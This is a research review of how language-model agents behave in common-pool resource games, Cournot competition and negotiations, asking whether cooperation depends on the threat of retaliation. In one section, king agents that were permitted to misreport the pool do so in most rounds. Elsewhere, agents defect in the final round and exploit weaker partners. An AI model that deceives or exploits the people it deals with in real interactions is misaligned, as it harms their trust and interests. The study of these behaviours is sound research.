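Most early collapses were bad for everyone, including the king. In the first round, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B kings took everything that was left. In one game, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left $78 and its king took $72, explaining that this gave a good immediate payoff and left a reasonable amount to regrow. The king calculated its payoff for that round correctly but ignored the other eleven rounds.

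The six models in the main table made better choices when asked directly. Borah gave them 50 questions that offered a choice between taking the maximum now and following a sustainable plan that would earn more over several rounds, and they chose correctly 92 to 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly.

The instructions may partly explain why the agents didn't act on what they knew. They give a formula for the agent's payoff "this month" but set no goal for the whole game. They explain that the remaining money doubles, but the prompts that Borah prints omit the rule that a pool below $12 collapses. GPT-4o-mini's king could therefore have expected its last $6 to become $12. That would still have been a very bad plan, though not as bad as the outcome suggests.

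In other games the peasants started the collapse. Peasants played by o3 reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each of them should take the full $30. One o4-mini peasant added that backward induction predicts maximum taking in every round. The round 11 calculation shows that this is wrong, because a self-interested king would rather preserve the pool. Taking $30 still makes sense for a peasant that expects the king to blunder or the other peasants to take $30 as well. That expectation can be self-fulfilling, because the king has little to protect once only $30 is left.

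Llama's groups failed differently. The peasants took $15 each, the king took $60, and the remaining $15 grew to $30. In the next round the king took nothing, but the pool collapsed because the peasants cut their demand too little. They took $9 each, more than twice what the smaller pool could sustain. They described $9 as a balanced choice that encouraged sustainability, which suggests they weren't retaliating against the king for his greed.

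Borah concludes that the powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool, citing a correlation of −0.86 across the eleven models between the share that agent takes and how long the pool lasts. Part of this correlation arises because the share is averaged over rounds. If the agent takes everything in round 1, its average share is 100% and the pool lasts one round. If it takes modest amounts for eleven rounds and everything in round 12, its average share is lower and the pool lasts longer.

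### Kings that waited for the last round

GPT-4o's kings behaved much more like the selfish king in the calculation. They took roughly $15 to $20 a round through round 11, then about $75 in round 12, which was most of what the peasants had left. Their written reasons changed too. In round 11, a king explained that moderate taking had kept the pool stable and protected its long-term payoff. In round 12, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" and calculated what would earn it the most that month. Borah found that in the GPT-4o games that reached round 12, every final-round explanation, from both kings and peasants, cited the lack of future regrowth.

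Borah didn't do the same check for o3, whose kings reached the last round in only two of five runs. Borah plots one of those two runs, in which the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last.

This is final-round defection, as in the two-player games, and it happens even when no agent has extra power. When all agents had equal power, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Flash each earned a group total of exactly 920 points in every run, and their agents took more than a sustainable share in 8.3% of decisions, or one round in twelve. Eleven rounds in which each agent takes $15 earn the group 11 × 80 = 880 points, and a last round in which all four take $30 earns 40, for the same total of 920. Borah's table of when agents first took too much lists no such round for citizens, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.3%.

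So cooperation among these equals probably also ended when no future rounds remained. The king's position adds a much larger reward for defecting in the last round.

GPT-4o's peasants are a partial exception. Across the five games with a king, they took more than a sustainable share in one of 180 decisions. At least 14 of their 15 final-round choices were therefore within that share, even though they wrote about maximizing their payoff for the month. They held back when there was no later round in which they could face retaliation or benefit from regrowth, but their stated goal suggests habit or miscalculation more than concern for the others.

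### Regrowth or retaliation?

A king that holds back until round 12, the last round, is protecting its own future payoff. That doesn't show that its cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation, because the last round removes both the peasants' chance to respond and the pool's regrowth.

SovSim doesn't separate the two, and it changes the others' capacity to retaliate less than the labels suggest. In every condition, the other three agents can respond to a greedy move by taking $90 of the next full pool. That leaves the offender at most $30, worth 10 points instead of the 20 it would earn if everyone took $15. Kings escape this threat only when they take so much that there is no next round. Going from boss to king raises only the amount the powerful agent can take and doesn't change the subordinates' options. In prisoner's dilemma terms, it mainly increases the temptation, T, and the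 falls in survival are not effects of a weaker threat.

The boss games are more informative about retaliation, because the boss can sometimes take the maximum without harming the pool. Suppose the workers take $9 each, leaving $93. If the boss then takes $30, the remaining $63 is enough to refill the pool to $120. Taking $30 instead of $9 raises the boss's score from 24 to 25.75 points and lowers each worker's by 5.25. Since the pool refills either way, the boss's only reasons to take less are how the workers might respond and any concern it has for them.

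An o3 boss faced this choice in round 1. It noted that the pool would refill whatever it did, but took $9 because a larger amount might look exploitative and lead the workers to take more in later months. This reasoning shows fear of retaliation, though it comes from a single written explanation. The boss also mentioned fairness, but as something to signal so that the workers would stay restrained.

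The possibility of retaliation did not deter GPT-5's boss, which took about $30 in every round while its workers took about $9. All five pools survived. The workers took more than their share only at the end. Taking more earlier would have punished the boss, but it would also have shrunk the pool for them. Each group consists of copies of one model, so a boss may exploit its workers partly because that model makes tolerant workers. Pairing the same boss with workers from other models would show how much this matters.

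As the boss, GPT-4o usually took $5 to $10, less than the pool could spare, and then about $28 in the last round. Worry about the workers' response could explain this restraint, but so could excessive caution about the pool, which the model's written reasoning emphasized.

An experimenter could separate the motives by replacing the peasants with scripts and refilling the pool to $120 after every round, whatever the agents take. In one version, each script always takes $15. In the other, each script takes $15 until the king takes everything, then takes $30 for the rest of the game. In the first version, a self-interested king that knows the rules should take everything every round, because that earns it 25 points a round and taking $15 earns it 20. In the second, it should wait until round 12, because taking everything earns it 25 points once and 10 in every later round. A king that takes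 $15 in both versions has some other reason for its restraint.

### Labels, written reasons and false reports

To test whether a model called "king" was just acting the way kings do in stories, Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" and reran the king condition on two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the resource still collapsed in all five runs, and the powerful agent took 98% of what was left each round, compared with 96% under the original labels. With GPT-4o, the resource still survived in all five runs, and the powerful agent took 30% under both sets of labels. The titles made little difference for these two models, which were the most destructive and the most restrained of the original six. Borah didn't repeat the test on the other nine models.

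Two people also read 360 written explanations from those six models and labelled each as prosocial (concerned with joint outcomes or others' welfare) or individualistic. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows the percentage of the powerful agent's explanations that were labelled prosocial.

| Model | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
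|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 90% | 50% |
| o3 | 83% | 78% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 57% | 0% |

These labels can't establish the models' motives. Borah sampled only ten explanations for each model, role and condition, and a model could talk about sustainability whether its plan was selfish or generous. GPT-4o's kings had the highest prosocial score in the table and still took most of the pool in round 12. One of them took nothing in round 1 and said it wanted to encourage sustainable behaviour from the peasants, but it had first said its goal was to maximize its own long-term payoff. An o3 king left exactly $60 and justified this only by the pool's regrowth and its own total over 12 months.

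Kings that could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, or 93.9%, across the six models. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never announced the true figure. GPT-4o and o3 account for 83 of the 115 rounds because their pools lasted longer, so the overall rate mostly reflects their behavior. The prompt told kings that the announcement didn't need to match the true value and warned peasants of this, so a false figure was closer to a permitted move than to a lie that broke the rules.

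Most kings announced less than the true amount, which encourages the peasants to take less. A king can then take the extra money for itself or leave it to protect the pool. In one game, o3's king announced $80 when the pool held $120 and then took nothing. On average, o3's kings took 42% of what was left when they could say nothing about the pool and 21% when they could misreport it. The other models' kings generally took as much or more.

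Across the six models, the power to misreport shortened survival by only 0.7 rounds, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It had a clearer effect on the king's share of the money left, which rose by about 9 percentage points. Across the eleven models, the number of surviving runs fell from 15 to 7, but five of those eight losses came from Gemini 3.1 Flash, whose five games were identical.

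### How people behave as bosses and kings

SovSim takes its payoffs and roles from an experiment in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), in which 280 students played for real money in groups of four. Each group played only one round, so nobody could respond to what a boss or king did. In the common-pool games, groups with a boss left about as much in the pool as groups of equals, while groups with a king left significantly less.

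Borah compares the models' first-round choices with these results and concludes that GPT-4o's kings were closest to human ones, taking $17.40 against a human average of $18.16. Borah's human figures for kings and peasants both need correcting. In the original study, each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 they were allowed to take, so the three together left about $70 in the pool. Borah lists $13.41 as the total they left, but that total can't be below $30, because three peasants can take at most $90 of the $120.

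The $18.16 figure has a similar problem. Cox and colleagues plot $30 minus the amount the king took, so an average of −$18.16 means that kings took about $48. The table uses the corrected human figures and converts the models' peasant figures to group totals in the same way. Borah's figures for what the models' kings took need no correction.

| King | Left by the peasants | Taken by the king | Share taken |
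|---|---|---|---|
| People, only round | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, round 1 of 12 | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3, round 1 of 12 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, round 1 of 12 | $75 | $60 | 80% |

In the first of 12 rounds, GPT-4o's kings took far less than human kings did, and Llama's came closest to the human amount. Round 12 is the fairer comparison because the human kings had no later rounds to consider. In that round, GPT-4o's kings took about $75, more than the human average.

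The human kings left about $22 on average when they could have taken it without consequence, so fear of retaliation can't explain their restraint. Cox and colleagues also ran a version with the same possible payoffs in which each person began with $10 of their own and could contribute to a shared fund that tripled the money. Peasants put in $15.84 each by value, slightly more than the $13.41 peasants left in the common pool, though the difference could be due to chance. But kings took only $0.63 from the fund on average, compared with $18.16 from the common pool on the same scale.

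Retaliation was impossible in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. A contribution makes the king better off than at the start, which gives the king a reason to repay it, while taking from a common pool makes the king worse off. However, the amount that a particular king's peasants contributed or left in the pool didn't significantly predict what that king did, which fits this explanation less well.

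Borah omitted the contribution version, partly because standard theories predict the same behaviour in both versions. That prediction is a reason to include it in a test of motives. If a model takes common money but not contributed money when payoffs and power are the same in both versions, it is responding to something other than the threat of retaliation.

People do worse under unequal power in repeated games as well. In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) gave one player more information and the right to take what others had provided or left. Groups earned less than under equal power, and the loss was larger when players took from a common resource.

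### Unequal stakes without unequal power

Agents can also differ in how much they gain from a resource. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, a model of firms that choose how much to produce. An agent that produces x units, each worth b to it, earns

x × (b − total production)

Each extra unit an agent produces lowers both agents' earnings per unit. When both agents had a valuation b of 15, they began at 5 units each, where neither could gain by changing only its own production, and earned 25 points each. By round 5, each had cut production to 3.75 and was earning 28.1. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other responded by producing more, then returned to 3.75 after its partner cut back. Near the announced end, one agent raised its production to 4.5, and the last move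 was exactly the selfish best response. The cooperation appears to depend on there being later rounds. However, a prompt that Yao and colleagues print for a related game includes advice to signal cooperation and punish exploiters, so the agents may not have arrived at the strategy on their own.

Yao and colleagues then widened the gap between the two valuations. The agents behaved alike and shared the market while the gap was small, but switched abruptly to selfish best responses once it was large. Yao and colleagues don't report how large the gap was at the switch or how many games they ran. They interpret the change as a limit on how much an agent will sacrifice to keep production equal.

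The payoffs suggest that the agent with more at stake stopped cooperating simply because it could earn more by competing. Suppose the valuations are 15 and 12. If both agents play selfish best responses, they produce 6 and 3 units, and the first earns 6 × (15 − 9) = 36 points. If they produce equal amounts, it can earn at most 28.1, so the threat of a return to competition can't deter it. By the same calculation, an agent with a valuation of 15 prefers competition once its partner's valuation drops below about 14.1. We would therefore expect a self-interested agent to switch abruptly, even if it had not become less fair or less afraid of its partner.

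The partner can still do at least as much harm as before. The first agent loses 6 points for each additional unit the partner produces at these quantities, compared with 5 when both valuations were 15 and both agents competed. The partner could still flood the market to punish the first agent, although it would lose points too. In the model by Colnaghi and colleagues, by contrast, unequal stakes come with unequal power to retaliate, because a player can retaliate only by withholding the benefit it provides.

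An experimenter could vary only the partner's ability to retaliate in the Cournot game by keeping both valuations at 15, fixing the partner's production at 3.75 for the whole match, and telling the agent that it is fixed. A self-interested agent should then produce about 5.6 units and earn 31.6 points every round, since its partner can't retaliate by producing more. An agent that stays at 3.75 gives up 3.5 points a round even though it faces no threat of retaliation.

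## Changing each side's leverage in a negotiation

Negotiators can hurt each other by refusing to agree. How much a refusal hurts depends on leverage, which can come from an outside option (what a negotiator gets without an agreement), time pressure on the other side, or the power to impose a loss. An experimenter can change any of these without changing what the two sides are negotiating over. If an agent is generous only because its partner could hurt it, its offers should shrink as the partner loses leverage.

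### How leverage should affect the split

In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution to the bargaining problem. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, it picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose an agent and its partner are dividing 100 units, and their outside options are 0 and 40. If the agent gets x, the product of the gains is

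x × (100 − x − 40) = x(60 − x)

which is largest when x is 30. The agent gets 30 and the partner 70, so each ends up 30 units better off than without a deal. In general, if the agent would get a without a deal and the partner would get p, the agent's share is

(100 + a − p)/2

A threat can produce the same split. If the partner has no outside option but can make the agent lose 40 units when talks fail, a is −40, p is 0 and the agent again gets 30. This assumes that the agent believes the threat and that the partner loses nothing by carrying it out.

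The table shows what each side would lose if the partner refused an equal split.

| Situation | Agent's loss | Partner's loss | Agent's share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leverage on either side | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Partner has an outside option of 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Agent has an outside option of 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| Partner can take 40 from the agent | 90 | 50 | 30 |

When the partner has an outside option, it loses less by refusing a deal. This makes its threat to refuse more believable but does not increase its ability to retaliate. An outside option for the agent reduces the partner's ability to retaliate, because the agent loses less if the partner refuses. A partner that can take 40 units from the agent can plainly retaliate, since it can leave the agent worse off than if it had never negotiated.

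Time pressure on the agent also increases the partner's ability to retaliate. If each round of delay destroys 60% of a deal's value to the agent, and the partner refuses a deal worth 50 units to the agent, the agent loses 30 units even if the partner accepts the same deal one round later. Time pressure on the partner increases how much the partner itself loses by refusing.

An agent that gives 70 units to a partner who could get 40 without a deal may be trying to equalize both sides' gains rather than avoid retaliation. That motive gives it no reason to offer more to a partner whose only leverage is a threat, so it might still offer that partner 50. Comparing the two situations is therefore more informative than testing either alone.

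Ignoring an outside option can also be sensible. If two equally patient sides take turns making offers, each can expect about 50 units, so the partner has no reason to leave for 40. The split should then change only when the outside option exceeds 50. Nash's 30–70 split fits better when talks might break down by accident and leave the partner with only 40.

### Leverage described in words

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the price of a house against a copy of itself. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. When neither side had extra leverage, the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. People in an earlier experiment had settled at $230,000.

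The researchers then wrote six scenarios. A strong party had good alternatives and no hurry, while a weak one had poor alternatives and was under pressure. The weak buyer, for example, had young children, a cramped apartment and no other house to consider. Only some prompts included details of the house and nearby sales. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars, and its first row shows how leverage should affect the price.

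| Model and prompt | Strong seller | Weak buyer | Strong buyer | Weak seller | Both weak | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price should be | High | High | Low | Low | Middle | Middle |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with details | 232.5 | 233.8 | 230.0 | 232.5 | 233.8 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with details | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |
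| GPT-4.1-nano, without | 232.5 | 235.0 | 231.0 | 232.5 | 231.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with details | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini, with details | 226.3 | 233.8 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Averaging the two "high" scenarios and the two "low" ones gives eight comparisons, two per model. Leverage moved the price in the expected direction in two of them, by about $2,000. It made no difference in four and moved the price in the opposite direction in the other two. For example, with house details, o4-mini's prices were about $5,000 lower when the seller had the advantage.

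Shah and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers to measure its opening position, its fastest rate of concession and its rigidity. Rigidity is close to 1 when a negotiator concedes in one short burst and close to 0 when it concedes steadily. Weak sellers still opened near the top of the range. With house details, the models tended to concede faster when they were strong than when they were weak, and o4-mini's buyer conceded fastest when it had the advantage. GPT-4.1-nano was the only model that was more rigid when strong (0.71) than when weak (0.54), but without house details it was less rigid when strong (0.24) than when weak (0.74). These measures are noisy and are weaker evidence than the prices, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the negotiations without extra leverage lasted only five or six turns on average.

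These results count against the idea that the models calculate precisely how much a partner could hurt them, but the prompts may explain part of the result. The strong and weak versions gave the same price limits. In bargaining theory, a price limit already reflects the outside option, because a buyer with better alternatives would not pay as much for this house. Nash's formula therefore gives $230,000 in every scenario. The prompts also gave strong and weak buyers the same target of $225,000, and most buyers opened there. Time pressure should still have affected the price, but Shah and colleagues had human data only for the version without extra leverage, so we don't know how much people would have responded.

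Poor bargaining skill is another explanation. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with the same scripted counterpart. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gain and GPT-5.5 captured 61%. GPT-4o-mini captured only 19%, while a simple script that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 39%. Telling GPT-4o-mini the counterpart's price limit, urgency and bargaining stance barely helped. A model that bargains this poorly could fail to use its leverage no matter how selfish it is.

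*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can work out what the other side values but don't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms. Opening offers heavily influenced the final agreements.

### Leverage stated as a number

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Neither side would earn anything without a deal, and the prompt told them how quickly delay would reduce each side's profit. A patience of 0.9 means a deal keeps 90% of its value after each round of delay. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the most capable were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

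In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, which *Information Bargaining* (2025) summarizes, a first proposer with patience m facing a responder with patience n gets a share of

(1 − n)/(1 − mn)

If the proposer and responder both have a patience of 0.9, the proposer gets 53%, but if the responder's patience is only 0.4, the proposer gets 94%. People respond to patience too. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations found that more patient buyers paid less.

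Liang and Xu compared the models with an equilibrium that also accounts for the buyer's private knowledge of demand. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit when one side had a patience of 0.4 and the other 0.9.

| | Impatient buyer | Patient buyer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium benchmark | 13% | 91% | 78 points |
| Models playing copies of themselves | 40% | 71% | 31 points |
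| Top models from different developers | 46% | 81% | 35 points |
| GPT-5.2 paired with GPT-5-mini | 26% | 67% | 41 points |

The models responded to leverage in the direction the benchmark predicts, but only 40 to 50% as strongly. Concern for fairness or incomplete calculation could have pulled the results towards an equal split. The written reasoning suggests that the models differed. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, while Gemini 3 Pro discussed the difference in patience and claimed 82 to 92% of the profit in its first offer. The comparison also changes both sides' patience at once, so it doesn't separate how much the partner's refusal harms the agent from how much it harms the partner.

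Liang and Xu report that four factors together explain only 15% of the variation in how the models split the profit, and that patience accounts for 90% of that explained part. The model's developer is not one of the four factors, but the split differed between developers. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba.

Capability had more effect on the size of the joint profit. The top models achieved 98.9% of the maximum, the middle tier 96.4% and the weakest tier 91.0%, before counting the cost of delay. Agreements took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them, while the top models never did. An experimenter who looked only at how much a weak model gave away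 could mistake these errors for generosity.

Patience affected the split in every tier, including the weakest, which contains GPT-4o-mini. Small models may therefore have ignored leverage in the house negotiations partly because the prompts described it in words instead of building it into the payoffs.

### Stronger negotiators against weaker ones

Pairing models of different ability changes their relative skill but not their leverage. When the weaker GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2, it got 35% of the profit. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer. The stronger model did better in both roles, although both had the same outside option and the same right to refuse.

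Across developers, the results depended more on bargaining style. The table shows the share of the profit that each developer's top model kept.

| Model | As buyer, against a copy | As buyer, against the other two | As seller, against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max looks like a strong buyer when it plays a copy of itself mostly because it concedes easily as a seller. Self-play can therefore make an agent seem ruthless when its partner is giving in.

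Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a similar mismatch with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The gap was smaller in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where buyers with weaker models paid about 2% more than buyers with DeepSeek-R1.

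These gaps don't show that the stronger agents exploited their partners because the partners couldn't retaliate. To test that, an experimenter would have to keep the mismatched pair and change only the weaker side's leverage.

### Vetoes and pointless threats

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a model represent three groups. One representative made the only final offer, and all three voted on it. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 representatives passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than no deal would have. Under unanimity, where each representative had a veto, they passed only two of 24, and both benefited all three groups. The vetoes protected the groups mainly by blocking bad offers, because the proposers rarely suggested a compromise.

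A larger experiment with Qwen3-Next-80B suggests that some proposers don't take a veto into account even after a reminder. In 54 of 60 games, they offered a plan that would hurt one group, and that group's representative vetoed it every time. One proposer chose a plan that would have given it 77 points and another group 33, although that group would get 42 without a deal. After the veto, the proposer got 41, its own payoff without a deal. Another plan would have given it 57 and benefited everyone.

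When Ali showed how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of mutually beneficial offers rose from 6 to 31. Unlike the models that gave too much away, these proposers became harsher because they overlooked their partners' leverage, and they lost points as a result.

Giving in to a threat doesn't prove that the threatened harm deterred the agent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, in which even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to harmful ones. A harmful threat might be to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, and a pointless one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers suggest this happens because people in the training text who make odd threats usually have some reason to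 think they will work. A test of deterrence should therefore include a harmless threat that costs the partner as much to carry out as the harmful one.

### Newer models and a seller with no alternative

The newest models in these negotiation studies used leverage much more precisely. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a one-shot trade. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for the only buyer who wants it, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then names a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it.

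Once the seller has spent the money, a deal creates $22,000 and neither side has an alternative, so the Nash solution would give each $11,000. But the buyer makes the only offer. When told that the seller had adapted the product, every buyer offered $1,000 or less. The seller could deprive the buyer of $21,000 by rejecting a $1,000 offer. This ability to retaliate did not restrain the buyers, and a seller that cares only about profit has no reason to use it.

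The sellers anticipated this. The table shows how often they adapted the product under different contracts, along with results from an earlier experiment with people.

| Contract | AI sellers | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 288 | 41.5% |
| Buyer may pay $15,000, otherwise no sale | 288 of 288 | 90.9% |
| Buyer may pay $15,000 or make its own offer | 0 of 288 | 67.2% |

The prompts told both agents to maximize their own side's profit. A second experiment removed that instruction, and sellers adapted the product just as often under these contracts. This result is evidence about how sellers protect themselves, and a kind seller would also avoid an investment it expected to lose money on.

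The contrast with the house negotiations suggests that language models' indifference to leverage won't necessarily last. The difference may be due to greater capability, but it may also be due to how the experiments presented leverage. Yao, Yang and colleagues gave their agents exact payoffs and a fixed order of moves, while Shah and colleagues mostly described leverage through personal circumstances. Testing Opus 5.5 and Sol on the house scenarios, with price limits that change along with the outside options, would help separate the two explanations.

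## Ruling out other explanations for a change in cooperation

The threat effect is the difference between cooperation rates with and without the threat of retaliation, so a factor that shifts both rates equally doesn't change it. A factor distorts the effect if it changes along with the threat, or if it pushes both rates so close to 0% or 100% that the threat can barely change them.

### The goal in the prompt

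A model that would share freely without instructions might still follow a prompt that tells it to maximize its own points. It would then defect in a one-shot game and cooperate when the partner can retaliate, just as a selfish agent would. In that case, the threat effect would show that the model follows instructions and can work out which action earns more points.

Tewolde and colleagues told their models, "Your objective is to maximize your total points received in the game". They did so because a game is a dilemma only if the points capture everything the players care about. Affonso's example prompt contains the rules, the history and a request for a choice, but no goal.

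| | Tewolde and colleagues | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Maximize own total points | None in the example prompt |
| Form of answer | A percentage for each action | One option |
| Past rounds shown | Last three | All |
| Length of game | One round, or an 80% chance of another | Usually ten announced rounds |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the first study's one-shot games but cooperated in a third of last rounds in the second study. The difference in goals could explain this, but so could any other difference listed in the table. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not run those conditions at scale.

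Some models defect without being told to be selfish. In Affonso's games, where the prompt gave no such instruction, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost stopped cooperating in the last round. Similarly, removing the instruction to maximize profit didn't make Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less cautious as sellers in the October 2026 trading experiment.

To test whether an instruction to pursue a selfish goal explains the threat effect, experimenters can run the threat and no-threat conditions both with and without that instruction. If the effect appears only with the instruction, then the effect depends on it. Even without the instruction, a model may assume that it should try to win points, so that version isn't neutral. The version with the instruction is more relevant to an agent whose user has asked for the best possible deal.

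The goal stated in a prompt can also contradict the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the numbers are penalties. If the partner defects, the penalty is 10 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. If the partner cooperates, the penalty is 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe these numbers as penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward. A selfish model that mistook the penalties for rewards would always cooperate, because cooperating has the larger number in both cases, and the researchers would record perfect cooperation.

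### Payoff size, language and persona

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged. In this game, defecting against a cooperator reduces a player's penalty by 2, and mutual defection gives each player a penalty 4 larger than mutual cooperation does. The threshold for δ against an unforgiving partner would therefore be 2/(2+4), or one third. If every penalty were a thousand times larger, the threshold would be 2,000/6,000, which is still one third.

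Han and colleagues tested whether models behave as if this were true. Five models played copies of themselves in 10,000 matches, each announced to last ten rounds, with the penalties multiplied by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompt also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors, and how many percentage points higher its cooperation rate was with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one.

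| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok's rate varied by 64 points, almost as much as the 67-point threat effect that Tewolde and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter who weakened a threat by shrinking a penalty from 6 to 0.06 could therefore see a large change in cooperation that the weaker threat didn't cause.

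The largest shifts in cooperation occurred with small payoffs, and there was no consistent pattern above the original size. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, multiplied the payoffs of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10 and saw no qualitative change in five models. Whole numbers are therefore a safer choice than fractions. It is safer still to keep the same numbers in both conditions and change only whether the partner can respond. If the payoffs have to change, a control that scales them all by the same factor shows how much change in cooperation to expect from the numbers alone.

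The prompt's language matters too. In each of the five models Han and colleagues tested, sensitivity to payoff size differed about twofold between languages, and four of the models were most sensitive in English. The faulty Arabic and Chinese goals make it hard to say how much of this difference comes from language itself. A test for a threat effect should compare prompts in one language, and the experimenter can then repeat the comparison in another.

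Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every payoff size when the prompt gave them a selfish persona, and all five models did so when no penalty exceeded 1. Han and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the models might have misread the prompt in one of two ways. A model with a selfish persona might have sought the larger number, even though the numbers were penalties. Or, because the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, a model with a cooperative persona might have cooperated with the police instead of the other suspect. Describing the game as a trade in which the players earn points would rule out both misreadings.

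Longer personas don't reliably steer a model either. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters, including a trusting student, a debtor and a vengeful young man. Four small open models played these characters in 15-round games in Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds. The trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, but Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B cooperated throughout most of their matches whichever character they played. The two "analytical" characters were the most likely to exploit their partner, but they played only 16 of the 160 matches. A test of retaliation should leave personas out or use the same ones in both conditions.

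### Recognizing the game, and repeating oneself

Models can recognize a famous game even when its options have neutral labels. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot matches, where the options were called A0 and A1, Gemini 3 Flash listed the payoffs and wrote "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The textbook advice for this game is to defect if it is played once, cooperate if it continues and defect in a known last round. A model could follow this advice from memory, and show a large threat effect, without working out what its partner could do to it.

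Removing the payoff numbers doesn't help. When Kundu and colleagues described only which outcomes each player preferred, the models made up payoffs to reason with, usually the standard ones for the game.

A better approach is to choose payoffs for which the textbook advice to cooperate in repeated games is wrong. As in the opening section, raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2.5 at a δ of 0.75 means a self-interested player should defect, even though the game still repeats and looks familiar. If a model defects in one-shot play but cooperates equally in both repeated versions, it isn't calculating whether the threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile. It may be reciprocating or recalling that repetition calls for cooperation.

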